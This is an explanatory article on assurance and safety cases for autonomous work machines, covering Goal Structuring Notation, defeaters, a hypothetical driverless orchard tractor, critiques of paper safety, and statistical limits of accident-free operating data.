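# Assurance cases and empirical evidence for the safety of autonomous machines

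## What is an assurance case, and what counts as evidence in it?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated context. The property can be security, reliability or something else a buyer or regulator cares about. Engineers call it a safety case when the top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and carmakers now write them for automated driving. Makers of work machines (mobile machines used off public roads in farming, mining, construction or warehousing) have mostly not written them. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, found that farming, mining and manufacturing had "almost completely neglected" assurance cases outside research.

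A claim of safety holds only for a particular use in a particular place. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines an assurance case as an argument that a system "will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment". *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, ends its definition of a safety case in nearly the same words. A tractor that is safe at walking pace in a fenced field may be dangerous beside a school path. For an autonomous machine, the main part of this context is its operating domain, which is the set of places, conditions and tasks in which its designers meant it to work autonomously.

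### Claims, arguments and the notation for them

A claim is a statement that the case has to support, such as "the machine stops before it reaches a person". Evidence is a record the argument relies on: an analysis, a test result, a simulation result or operating data. The argument connects the evidence to the claim. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, distinguishes two kinds of step in the argument. In a reasoning step, smaller claims together support a larger one. In an evidential step, someone judges whether a record is good enough to treat the claim it supports as settled.

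A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in an assurance case. Rushby compares defeaters in an argument to hazards in a system, and suggests that reviewers look for them just as systematically. People use the term "safety case" loosely, and some mean only the argument. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for the argument together with the documents it cites.

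Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a rectangle holds a claim, called a goal, and a circle, called a solution, cites an item of evidence. The author can put a parallelogram, called a strategy, between a goal and the smaller goals below it to explain how they support it. Arrows with solid heads run from each claim to whatever supports it. Arrows with hollow heads run to the context, to assumptions (ovals marked A, which the author states without support) and to justifications (ovals marked J). The arrows may not form a loop, so a claim cannot support itself.

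SCSC's worked example is a factory press. The top goal is that the press is acceptably safe to operate in a named plant, and context boxes point to documents that define the press, its operation and the plant. One strategy covers every identified operating hazard, and another covers every applicable standard. One hazard is that an operator's hand gets caught in the drive machinery. Two claims address it: a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts, and the press halts if anyone tampers with the cage. An inspection report supports the first claim, but the second has no support yet, and the gap is visible in the diagram. In GSN, a hollow diamond under a claim's box shows that the author has left the claim undeveloped.

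An argument can be wrong even if its diagram shows evidence under every branch. SCSC warns that using GSN "does not establish the truth of that argument".

### Where the method came from

British nuclear engineers began writing safety cases for their designs after the reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, and legislation made safety cases compulsory in 1965. The idea spread to other industries through a government committee under Lord Robens, which argued in 1972 that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals instead of prescribing methods. Two years later an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. After a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy, the European Community issued a directive requiring hazardous plants to produce a safety report.

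Safety cases spread to offshore oil after 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the disaster recommended them for the whole offshore industry. Rushby, the source for this history, notes that reportable offshore accidents in Britain fell by more than 75% within a decade. It is hard to know how much of that fall the safety cases caused, because Britain changed its whole approach to regulating the industry at the same time.

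These early cases were narratives. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design whose emergency shutdown system relied on computers. The engineers preparing its safety case had no good way to cover the computers in a narrative, so they required an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. Authors still wrote that argument as continuous prose, and reviewers had to search the text for it. The University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)* says York's researchers developed the notation in the 1990s because of this lack of clarity. Defense, transport and medical-device companies adopted it. In Britain the Ministry of Defence included goal-based safety arguments in its standards, and in the United States the Food and Drug Administration asked makers of infusion pumps for safety cases. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, extended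 the approach to driverless vehicles.

### Why it appeals for autonomous machines

Functional safety standards such as IEC 61508 require more rigorous software development when the software controls a greater risk. An engineer works out a Safety Integrity Level (SIL) for each safety function, then picks from the development measures listed in a table for that level. The tables assume that a programmer specified the software's behavior. A neural network that detects people in camera images learns its behavior from training examples, and Adler and Klaes found that the tables did not cover such networks.

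They also doubted that anyone could just add a table for neural networks. At SIL 4, the strictest level, a safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of learned models on common classification tasks between one in ten and one in a thousand. The comparison is rough because the numerical targets formally apply to random hardware faults, and detecting people from a slow tractor may not require SIL 4. Still, the gap is large enough that a developer cannot rely on the network alone. The safety argument must also include other safeguards, such as the machine's speed limit, a second sensor or a fence.

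Since 2022, ISO has published a specification for AI in road vehicles and *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), which is part of a series on autonomous farm machinery. The series sets out general design principles and leaves the detailed requirements to later standards for particular machines.

Experience with autonomous machines is also limited. Bishop and colleagues observe that compliance with accepted practice works well as a safety argument when the practice is based on long experience, and less well when technology changes fast. In an article published by KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardization, Adler and Klaes call assurance cases the tool of choice for new safety-critical technology with too little real-world experience behind it. An assurance case lets developers choose their own analyses and tests, provided they explain why these are enough.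 But developers are also short of evidence, because they have little experience with the technology to draw on.

### Four kinds of evidence

The evidence in a safety case for an autonomous machine comes from design analysis, controlled trials, simulation and operating data. These sources differ in what someone has observed.

In design analysis, engineers study drawings, code and models. They may list every way a component can fail and trace the effects (failure modes and effects analysis), or start from an accident and work back to its possible causes (fault tree analysis). *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance* (2025) applies a mathematical form of design analysis, probabilistic model checking, to a robot that treats strawberry plants with light. A model of this sort needs a figure for how often the detector misses a person. The analyst directly observes only the documented design,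 so that figure has to come from somewhere else.

In a controlled trial, experimenters put a dummy, an obstacle or a person in front of the real machine under conditions they choose. They observe real behavior, but only in the situations they thought to stage. In the University of Lincoln's *HRI: Live Detection Tests* (2025), a procedure for farm robots, an outside observer marks each response of the robot as correct or incorrect. The procedure covers only detection, and a separate test covers stopping. A robot must pass an offline detection test before anyone stands in front of it.

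In simulation, developers run the machine's software in a virtual orchard with virtual people in it. They can test far more situations than they could stage in reality, including ones too dangerous to try. The results show how the software responds to the model, so the claim that the real machine would respond the same way in a real orchard needs separate evidence.

Operating data come from ordinary work, in situations nobody arranged. In *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines*, Shutske, an agricultural safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, points out that new farm machines have no injury history. Shutske considers a count of hours without an injury only a start, and also wants to know what the machine encountered during those hours and how its safety functions performed.

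Exposure is how much a machine has operated in situations where the harm in question could occur, measured in miles, hours or encounters. An encounter is an occasion on which a person comes close enough that the machine's safety functions must act. A thousand hours in an empty field include no encounters, so they give almost no evidence about whether the machine stops for people. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

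ISO's standard for autonomous farm machinery lists inspection, measurement, test, simulation and analysis as verification methods. It permits others but does not list operating experience, which is understandable in a standard for designers, who have no operating record when they start. Bishop and colleagues, writing about critical systems in general, do list field experience.

### A driverless orchard tractor

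A hypothetical tractor mows between rows of apple trees with nobody on board. Its operating domain is one fenced orchard, from dawn to dusk, on dry or damp grass, at no more than 6 km/h. Pickers and maintenance staff may be among the trees, and a child from the farmhouse might wander in.

The top claim is that the tractor, working autonomously in this domain, injures people no more often per hour than human-driven tractors doing the same job. Their injury rate is the benchmark, the rate of harm against which to judge the autonomous machine. Four smaller claims would support the top one.

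| Claim | Evidence a manufacturer can have on paper | Evidence that needs new measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the tractor detects people early enough to stop | Sensor specifications, field-of-view drawings, hazard analysis | Trials among real trees, with a count of misses by posture, clothing, light and foliage |
| Stopping: the tractor and mower stop before they reach a detected person | Braking calculations from mass, speed and slope | Stopping distances with the mower attached, on damp grass and the steepest row |
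| Faults: a failed sensor, computer or brake line brings the tractor to a halt | Failure analyses, fault trees, suppliers' reliability figures | Tests with deliberately injected faults, then failure records from the field |
| Encounters: people enter the tractor's path no more often, and in no other ways, than the case assumes | Work schedules, access rules, estimates from farmworkers | Counts of encounters over whole seasons |

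The encounter claim is easy to forget, because it is about people and not about the machine. Simple arithmetic shows why it belongs. Let *e* be the number of encounters per hour, *m* the probability that the tractor misses the person, and *s* the probability that it fails to stop in time for a person it has detected. The expected number of contacts per hour is then

*e* × (*m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*).

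Suppose, for illustration, that there is one encounter every ten hours and that *m* and *s* are each one in a thousand. The tractor then hits someone about once in 5,000 hours. If people turn up ten times as often, the same machine hits someone about once in 500 hours. The number of these contacts that cause injury depends on speed and on the mower. Because *m* is an average over the encounters that actually happen, a trial with standing adults gives the wrong value for an orchard full of crouching pickers. An unnoticed fault is worse, because a failed sensor can raise *m* to one.

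Test procedures for the detection claim already exist. *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* (Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a French protocol that suits this tractor well. Testers place a heated child dummy in the field or between orchard rows, standing, lying along the direction of travel or lying across it, and check that the vehicle stops before it or its implement touches the dummy. A Japanese protocol uses one standard obstacle, the size of a seated person, to represent both people and objects. A protocol only describes a test, so the circle under the detection claim stays empty until someone runs the test on this tractor.

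### What the argument cannot supply

Adler and Klaes write that assurance cases "help deal with empirical evidences but cannot generate them". A safety case needs both trials and operation to produce the evidence and an argument to organize it and show where it is missing. SCSC describes projects that give a regulator stacks of safety reports without explaining what the reports are meant to demonstrate. A log of 5,000 uneventful hours has much the same problem if nobody can tie it to a claim.

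SCSC also says that authors who find no evidence at the bottom of a branch should search further. If they still find none, they must weaken the claim until the existing evidence supports it, then work back up the diagram and weaken every higher claim that depended on it. Suppose the manufacturer has tested the orchard tractor only at midday, on dry grass, with standing adults. It must limit the detection claim, and the top claim that depends on it, to those conditions. Unless the manufacturer runs more trials, the farmer then can't use the tractor at dusk and has to keep pickers out of the rows it is mowing.

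Claims about encounters need checking after the tractor starts work, because the farm can change even if the machine does not. Adler and Klaes recommend safety performance indicators for this. Each indicator is a measured quantity tied to a claim in the safety case, with a threshold. If the quantity breaches the threshold, the claim is false. For example, if the case assumes one encounter every ten hours but the tractor logs one every hour through the harvest, the claim is false and the manufacturer has to redo the calculation based on it.

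## What can an assurance case establish about safety, and what can it not?

An assurance case can fail because a claim does not follow from the smaller claims beneath it, or because it follows from something untrue. Rushby separates the checks for these two problems. Reviewers judge the reasoning steps by logic, asking whether the larger claim must be true if all the smaller ones are. They judge the evidential steps epistemically, by asking whether the records give good enough grounds for believing the lowest claims.

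A step in the argument is deductive if the truth of the smaller claims guarantees the larger one, and inductive if it only makes the larger one likely. Rushby would allow only deductive steps in the reasoning part of a case, so that all the doubt is in the evidence, where reviewers can look for it. There is no agreed way to judge an inductive step, so authors are tempted to add extra support "just in case", which makes the argument longer without clearly making it stronger. Rushby calls his proposal radical and leaves open whether it is feasible.

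A careful reader can find logical gaps in an assurance case without testing the machine. In the orchard tractor example, the top claim doesn't follow even if all four claims about detection, stopping, faults and encounters are true. Those claims yield a number of contacts per hour, while the top claim compares injuries with those from human-driven tractors. The case also needs the injury rate for human-driven tractors, a claim about how often a contact injures someone, and a claim about injuries without contact, such as those from a stone thrown by the mower. Rushby gives a similar example from aviation, where an argument that a component is safe in the air, on the ground and in between needs the assumption that there are no other modes. A case for the tractor might likewise cover mowing and turning but omit the drive back to the shed.

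Suppose the author repairs them, and the detection claim now reads that the tractor misses no more than one person in a thousand. The evidence is a midday trial in which the tractor detected a standing adult dummy 50 times out of 50. A detector that misses one person in fifty would still pass that trial more than a third of the time (0.98 to the power of 50 is about 0.36). With that miss rate, and the earlier assumptions of one encounter every ten hours and one failed stop in a thousand, the tractor would hit someone about once in 480 hours instead of once in 5,000. These figures cover only standing adults. The argument is still valid, since the top claim would follow if the detection claim were true. But nobody has shown that the detection claim is true, so the top claim has no support, and redrawing the diagram would not change that.

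Rushby would let reviewers require stronger evidence for parts of the system that pose more risk. That is sensible, but someone still has to choose and defend the threshold for each part.

### Looking for holes with defeaters

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters, the objections reviewers can raise against a case, by their target. A rebutting defeater gives reason to think a claim is false, such as a video of the tractor driving at a picker without slowing. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. For example, the testers may have used a heated dummy on a cold morning, when a thermal camera detects a warm body more easily than on a hot afternoon. An undercutting defeater challenges the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, adults are taller than children, so tests with adults don't show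 that the tractor detects a child.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) built a search for defeaters, or sources of doubt, into argument templates for autonomous systems with learned components. They wrote the templates for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, and ministry staff and outside experts from the United States and Germany reviewed parts of them at two workshops. People using the templates start by listing defeaters, such as a hazard missing from the analysis, thin test coverage or personal bias. They may also write a counter-case, which argues that the claim is false. They then add claims and evidence to answer each defeater, so the weakest parts of the case grow the most.

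Bloomfield and Rushby's own method, set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), requires this search. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that a case under this method is incomplete until its authors have either refuted each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Since new threats can appear after a system enters service, that paper also proposes a way to rank defeaters so that a team deals with the most significant first.

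"Every potential defeater" can only mean every defeater that somebody thought of. Refuting one often takes a measurement. An engineer who suspects that the tractor misses crouching pickers has no reason to change their mind until someone tests it with a crouching dummy. The manufacturer can instead accept the doubt, which doesn't reduce the risk but does put it in writing, where a buyer or regulator can object to it.

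### Arguments that fail on their own

In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019), Kane, Black and Koopman collected lessons from credible and faulty safety arguments they had seen, mostly for driverless road vehicles. Koopman republished the paper in parts on a blog, including *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) and *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019). The posts mostly don't name the developers or count how often each fault occurred, so the collection shows what can go wrong but not how common each fault is.

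An argument that a machine is safe because it conforms to a standard fails if the standard was written for something else. American cars must meet federal safety standards, but these concentrate on mechanical and electrical matters and don't cover software well enough for a safety case. Companies' private guidelines have the further weakness that outsiders haven't examined them. Even a suitable standard can contain a hidden assumption that is false for autonomous machines. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard partly by how well a driver could control it. A competent driver presses harder on the brake when the power assist fails, and keeps the car straight when a tire bursts. Engineers who count on this can often develop the part concerned less rigorously. Without a driver, the autonomous system has to do everything the driver would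 have done. A company that sells an autonomy kit for an ordinary tractor has the same problem, and it may never see the analysis in which the tractor's maker relied on the driver. Kane and colleagues advise such companies to run their own failure analysis of the base vehicle, and to assume that defects reported in comparable production vehicles can occur in theirs.

"Proven in use" is the argument that a component has worked for a long time with few failures. It holds only if the new use resembles the old one. Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial navigation system in Ariane 5 because of this argument, and flight 501 failed. The service record may also be wrong, because people seldom report a fault that a backup caught. Engineers who then remove the backup because the record shows no accidents may be removing what prevented them. Kane and colleagues see aspects of this in the accidents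 with the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. In a driverless vehicle, the backup is usually a human safety driver. By the same reasoning, a season with an attendant walking beside the orchard tractor is evidence about the tractor and the attendant together.

Records from human-operated machines have a different gap, which Kane and colleagues call the human filter. If drivers always slow down for tight curves, the accident record won't show that an automatic braking system works badly in them. An autonomous car that takes the curves faster will expose the flaw. Farmers may also avoid some hazards so routinely that those hazards never appear in accident statistics.

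Field testing alone is not enough to show that a machine is safe, partly because of the amount required, which the next section calculates. Testing also tends to turn into debugging, where the team drives, finds a problem, fixes it and drives on. Aerospace engineers call this "fly-fix-fly". It can improve a machine, but it is a flawed safety argument because the team dismisses each failure as fixed, so no failure ever counts against the machine. A fix can also introduce a new fault. A team that relies on testing alone has to restart its count of failure-free operation from zero after every change that could affect safety. And when there are very many rare faults, removing even a lot of them hardly reduces the total.

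The usual statistics for field testing also assume that failures occur independently. Kane and colleagues point out that they often don't. On Halloween, for example, a whole fleet encounters strange-looking pedestrians on the same evening. A fleet of orchard tractors would face a similar problem at harvest, when ladders, bins and unfamiliar workers appear on every farm within a few weeks.

Simulation lets developers test rare events without waiting for them to happen, but developers still need to know which rare events matter. Even a perfect simulator won't test for a picker under a tarpaulin if nobody thinks to include one. Software that has been fixed until it passes every scenario is known to be free only of the bugs those scenarios can reveal. Whether the simulator resembles reality is a separate problem. Formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that software has some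 property, is also only as good as the assumptions behind the proof, and an unusual event can break them.

The evidence is still useful. A manufacturer can conform to a suitable standard, test in the field and simulate, using each to cover gaps in the others. For an immature system, Kane and colleagues suggest also arguing that the operator will monitor for near misses and odd situations, and respond before a similar one causes a loss. That argument is reasonable if odd situations come one at a time, but at harvest several may come at once.

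### Paper safety and confirmation bias

A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found the document full of errors. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict: "It missed the key dangers. It was essentially a 'paperwork' exercise." According to MIT's *risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the inquiry considered the use of safety cases a major contributor to the accident and said it had created a "culture of paper safety". The page describes workplaces where employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

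Haddon-Cave also wrote that safety cases are about "managing risk, not assuming safety", so the people who prepared the Nimrod safety case misused the method. Their misuse doesn't excuse the method, because the diagram of a bad case looks much like the diagram of a good one, and an organization can file either.

Nancy Leveson, a critic of the approach, has raised a related objection since 2011: safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes. Someone writing a safety case starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and then gathers support for it, which seems very likely to produce the bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) goes further, reporting that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case free of this bias.

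Not everyone who works with safety cases sees this problem. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 exchange on a safety engineers' mailing list, one participant replied to Leveson that companies submit the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to safety-case regulators. The participant saw no systematic bias under safety cases, but did see bias in the rules, such as a clause in IEC 61508 with weak requirements for accepting old software as proven in use. This is one person's experience, but it is a reminder that the alternatives to safety cases have biases too.

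Rushby takes the bias seriously and thinks the best counterweight is criticism from many reviewers with different points of view. He worries most that perhaps only the developers and a regulator ever read a custom-made safety case, whereas a whole industry examines a published guideline. He therefore recommends that most authors adapt templates that the wider community has already criticized. A regulator who never reads the case can't provide even minimal criticism. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) includes among the standing criticisms Rena Steinzor's point that the method's value depends on the regulatory culture.

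### Confidence as a number

A reviewer who has read the whole case still has to decide whether it is good enough. A score would be convenient, and researchers have proposed many ways to calculate one. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of them for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five used Bayesian belief networks, in which an analyst enters probabilities for the lowest nodes and software calculates the rest. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which track uncertainty separately from belief. One used weighted averages.

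Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each proposal's own worked example, then altered the inputs to see whether the method would give an absurd answer. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve proposals. Only two proposals came with any empirical assessment. The rest relied on an example with a plausible result, which doesn't show that other results will be plausible. Graydon and Holloway concluded that these techniques need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether a critical system can enter service.

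A calculation of overall confidence can be misleading. Suppose a reviewer of the tractor's case has 95% confidence in each of the claims about stopping, faults and encounters, and 10% confidence in the detection claim. A plain average gives 74%, but the top claim is true only if all four of these claims are. If the four doubts are independent, the probability of that is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10, or about 9%. Multiplying is better than averaging here, but the doubts may not be independent, and the 10% was a guess.

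The defenders of assurance cases have largely given up on expressing confidence as a single score. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which builds on Assurance 2.0, reports Bloomfield and Rushby's view that no single measurement can capture confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues call the arithmetic of combining doubts a research topic and expect reviewers to judge qualitatively in many situations. Rushby does see a use for probability in weighing the evidence for one claim, where the analyst may have test results. That seems right, because a measured miss rate with an error margin becomes less informative when someone blends it with opinions about the brakes.

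### Do safety cases make anything safer?

Hardly anyone has tried to find out what assurance cases can establish about safety. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed the literature around 2020 in *Safety Cases* and judged the evidence for the method's value to be poor. They work at the University of York, where much of the method comes from, so their criticism isn't hostile.

The main study they found, which Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill carried out for NASA in 2017, combined a literature review with interviews of practitioners. It identified seven claims about what assurance cases do, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and that they organize information better. Many practitioners were positive about assurance cases. But the study relied on their own reports, and the literature it reviewed contained very little systematic measurement, so it doesn't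 show whether the systems became safer. Accounts of big projects such as the Channel Tunnel are, in Habli and colleagues' words, "little more than detailed anecdotes". The fall in British offshore accidents after Piper Alpha is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive either, because the regulations also changed.

Aviation shows that an industry can achieve excellent safety without assurance cases. Developers of airliner software follow a guideline called DO-178C, which sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and doesn't require an explicit argument. When Rushby wrote in 2015, investigators had traced some serious airplane incidents to faulty requirements but none to faulty software. However, the industry relied on decades of experience that the maker of a driverless tractor lacks.

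Habli and colleagues explain that better studies are scarce because companies keep their safety cases confidential, few funders pay for this research, and no manager will approve developing the same system twice to compare methods. They also reject "Do safety cases have any effect?" as an experimental question, because writing one always has some effect, if only by using money that could have gone to another safety activity. For the tractor's manufacturer, three months of an engineer's time on the argument might be three months not spent on trials among the trees.

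Habli and colleagues propose a study comparing three approaches to assuring a piece of aircraft software: a safety case with an explicit argument in GSN, a detailed hazard log showing that every risk is low or tolerable, and the standard DO-178C documentation. Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to see whether engineers came to understand better how the software could contribute to hazards. They would then count safety events caused by the software over five years of operation. The hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument makes little difference for the wheel brakes of a piloted aircraft, which engineers understand well, but reduces accidents for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. Habli and colleagues concede that the study would be expensive and think observational case studies are more practical.

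If that hypothesis is right, autonomous work machines are where safety cases should help most. At present it's only a hypothesis.

### Methods that specify the evidence

The most useful reply to the charge that assurance cases are just paperwork is to make the people who write them gather evidence. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at York (2026) try to do this in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. SACE runs alongside development in eight stages with 31 activities, and each stage ends with a pattern for the corresponding part of the argument. The team has to do the work that produces the evidence before filling in the pattern.

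In the first stages, the team defines the operating domain and the scenarios within it, then looks for hazards, including those that come from the machine's own decisions. From these the team writes a "safe operating concept", which specifies how the machine must behave to stay safe, and turns it into safety requirements. At each level of the design, the team must either show evidence that a requirement is met or carry it down to the next level, which makes it hard to lose a requirement unnoticed. Small black squares in the argument mark where the author must justify confidence in something the rest depends on, for example that the list of hazards is good enough.

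One stage is devoted to what happens when the machine leaves its operating domain. For the orchard tractor, this means showing that it detects when fog comes down or dusk ends, that it hands over or stops safely, and that it remains acceptably safe until someone fetches it. A manufacturer could write the whole table of claims in the previous section without considering this behaviour, which someone will have to test.

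Hawkins and colleagues also list what SACE leaves out. It assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined, it covers development but not operation, and it refers developers to separate guidance for machine-learning components. For the tractor, that leaves out the benchmark, the counts of encounters over whole seasons and the network that detects people, which are arguably the hardest parts of the case. SACE does give manufacturers a list of questions that they can't answer through desk work alone, and a reviewer can check whether they answered them.

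### A published case for a nuclear robot

Few companies publish safety cases, but *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) outlines one for a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond where a nuclear site stores spent fuel under more than ten meters of water. The British nuclear regulator and Sellafield Ltd. commented on the case.

The top claim is that the robot is adequately safe. Anderson and Dennis set out what a full case would contain below that claim. It would start with a study of the alternatives that explains why the site needs an autonomous robot. The hazard analysis, the safety requirements and the evidence that the design meets them would follow, along with the site's safety management and compliance with standards and good practice. British law also requires the operator to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.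 The robot could splash contaminated water, break down where nobody can retrieve it or set off hydrogen at the surface, but Anderson and Dennis work through only one hazard, a collision with the pond or its contents. They put the resulting radiation dose at less than 2 millisieverts.

Anderson and Dennis offer two ways to deal with collisions. In the first, whiskers around the robot press small switches when they touch something, and the switches cut the power to the propellers. This is crude, since a more capable robot could have steered away, but engineers can predict how such a simple device behaves and estimate how often it fails. Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that a site could use this method now.

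In the second method, the robot avoids the obstacle by itself. A learned image classifier and an independent sensor, such as sonar or lidar, both watch for obstacles, and either can raise the alarm. A controller that follows explicit rules then chooses an evasive action. Because the rules are explicit, engineers can use software to explore the situations they allow and check that the rules always produce the desired result. The paper makes no safety claim about the image classifier and describes such a claim as infeasible for now. The tools for verifying the controller were still academic software when the paper was written.

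Much of the document consists of placeholders because the robot it describes doesn't exist, so there are no test reports. It has no measured failure rate for the whiskers and no record of how often such a robot bumps into things. The outline is still informative because it shows that, in the version a site could use today, the safety argument for collisions doesn't depend on the artificial intelligence.

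The orchard tractor can use only part of this solution. It would also benefit from a simple, separate device that stops the machine, provided that the autonomy system can't overrule it. Kane and colleagues have seen designs in which supposedly non-critical software could override the safety check, which made both critical without anyone treating them that way. But a whisker detects an obstacle by touching it, which is acceptable for a concrete wall but not for a child in front of a mower. The tractor's guard has to sense people at a distance, through leaves, and someone has to measure how often it misses them.

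### When a language model writes the argument

Assurance cases are long. One for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). Developers would like help with them, and large language models are an obvious candidate because they generate text. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), a set of slides for NASA, quotes the American aviation regulator's expectation that AI could generate certification documents automatically. Graydon and Lehman set out to see whether there was "any science behind the buzz".

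Yu and colleagues had four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) review four assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing, which produced 960 reviews. A human assessor rated the reviews and found those produced with step-by-step instructions mostly informative. In the safety case for an infusion pump, DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged a claim about preventing overdoses that had no support. The same case gave two claims the same label, and Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged both as unsupported, although one had plenty of support. The models also sometimes missed claims that the diagram marked as undeveloped.

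Each model also scored the cases, but the models disagreed on the scores. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was below 0 in nine of twelve comparisons and never reached 0.15. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers are still necessary.

All four models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes like confusing two labels. But a better model will not fix everything. The reviewers in this study flagged problems with test reports and other documents they had never received. A developer can solve that by supplying the documents, if they exist.

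More recent work concentrates on defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) covers how to describe and manage them, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) covers how software can grade those written by language models. Using a language model to raise doubts is safer than using it to write the case, because a persuasive argument for a false claim can get someone hurt, while a bad defeater wastes some of a reviewer's time.

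Whether automation helps also depends on why people's cases are good. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, suggests that people may produce good cases despite the struggle, so a machine that removes it is pure gain. Or the struggle may be what makes the cases good, and the machine would take that away. Habli and colleagues had the same worry about automation in general, that perhaps safety cases work by making engineers understand their system and automation would remove that benefit. No one seems to have measured which possibility is closer to the truth. Bloomfield expects that engineers who now have to justify using AI for this work will one day have to justify not using it.

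A long and coherent safety case used to be weak evidence that engineers had spent months thinking about the machine. With a language model, a manufacturer can now produce one in hours, but measuring stopping distances on damp grass takes as much work as before. Reviewers should therefore start with the evidence at the bottom of the case and ask for the raw trial records: how many runs there were, with which dummies, on which version of the software, and what happened in the runs that failed. A language model can help reviewers by listing dozens of ways in which foliage might hide a picker from the tractor. The manufacturer then has to test these in the orchard with a dummy.

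## How much accident-free operation would show that a machine is safe?

Suppose a fleet of driverless orchard tractors has worked for *T* hours without seriously injuring anyone. The true injury rate could still be well above zero, because a dangerous machine can, by chance, injure no one for a while. But very high rates are implausible given this record, and a short calculation shows how high the rate could plausibly be.

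If injuries happen independently and at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the number of injuries in *T* hours follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. Under this model the probability of no injuries at all is exp(−*λT*), which shrinks as the rate rises. It falls to 5% when

exp(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *λ* = −ln(0.05)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*.

This value is the 95% upper bound on the rate. A tractor with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. The bound doesn't mean that the tractor has a 95% probability of being safe.

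To show that its tractor causes fewer than one serious injury per million hours, the manufacturer needs 3 million injury-free hours. A hundred tractors each working 1,000 hours a year would take 30 years to accumulate them, and the manufacturer would have replaced the model by then. If one injury occurs during the *T* hours of operation, the manufacturer must use the injury rate *λ* at which the chance of *at most one* injury is 5%. Solving exp(−*λT*) × (1 + *λT*) = 0.05 gives *λT* ≈ 4.7, so the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 47 years.

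A tractor that is safer than required can easily fail this test. If its true injury rate is half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million hours without an injury. To have about a three in four chance, its true rate must be a tenth of the permitted rate.

Counting milder events is much quicker. To show that a machine makes contact with a person less than once per 5,000 hours, the manufacturer needs 15,000 hours without contact, which the same fleet works in about eight weeks. The manufacturer also has to show how often a contact injures someone.

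### The RAND calculation for cars

Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organization, did this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Their benchmark was the 2013 American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

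Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles autonomous vehicles would have to drive to measure their failure rate, or to show that it is lower than that of human drivers.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, if no events occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
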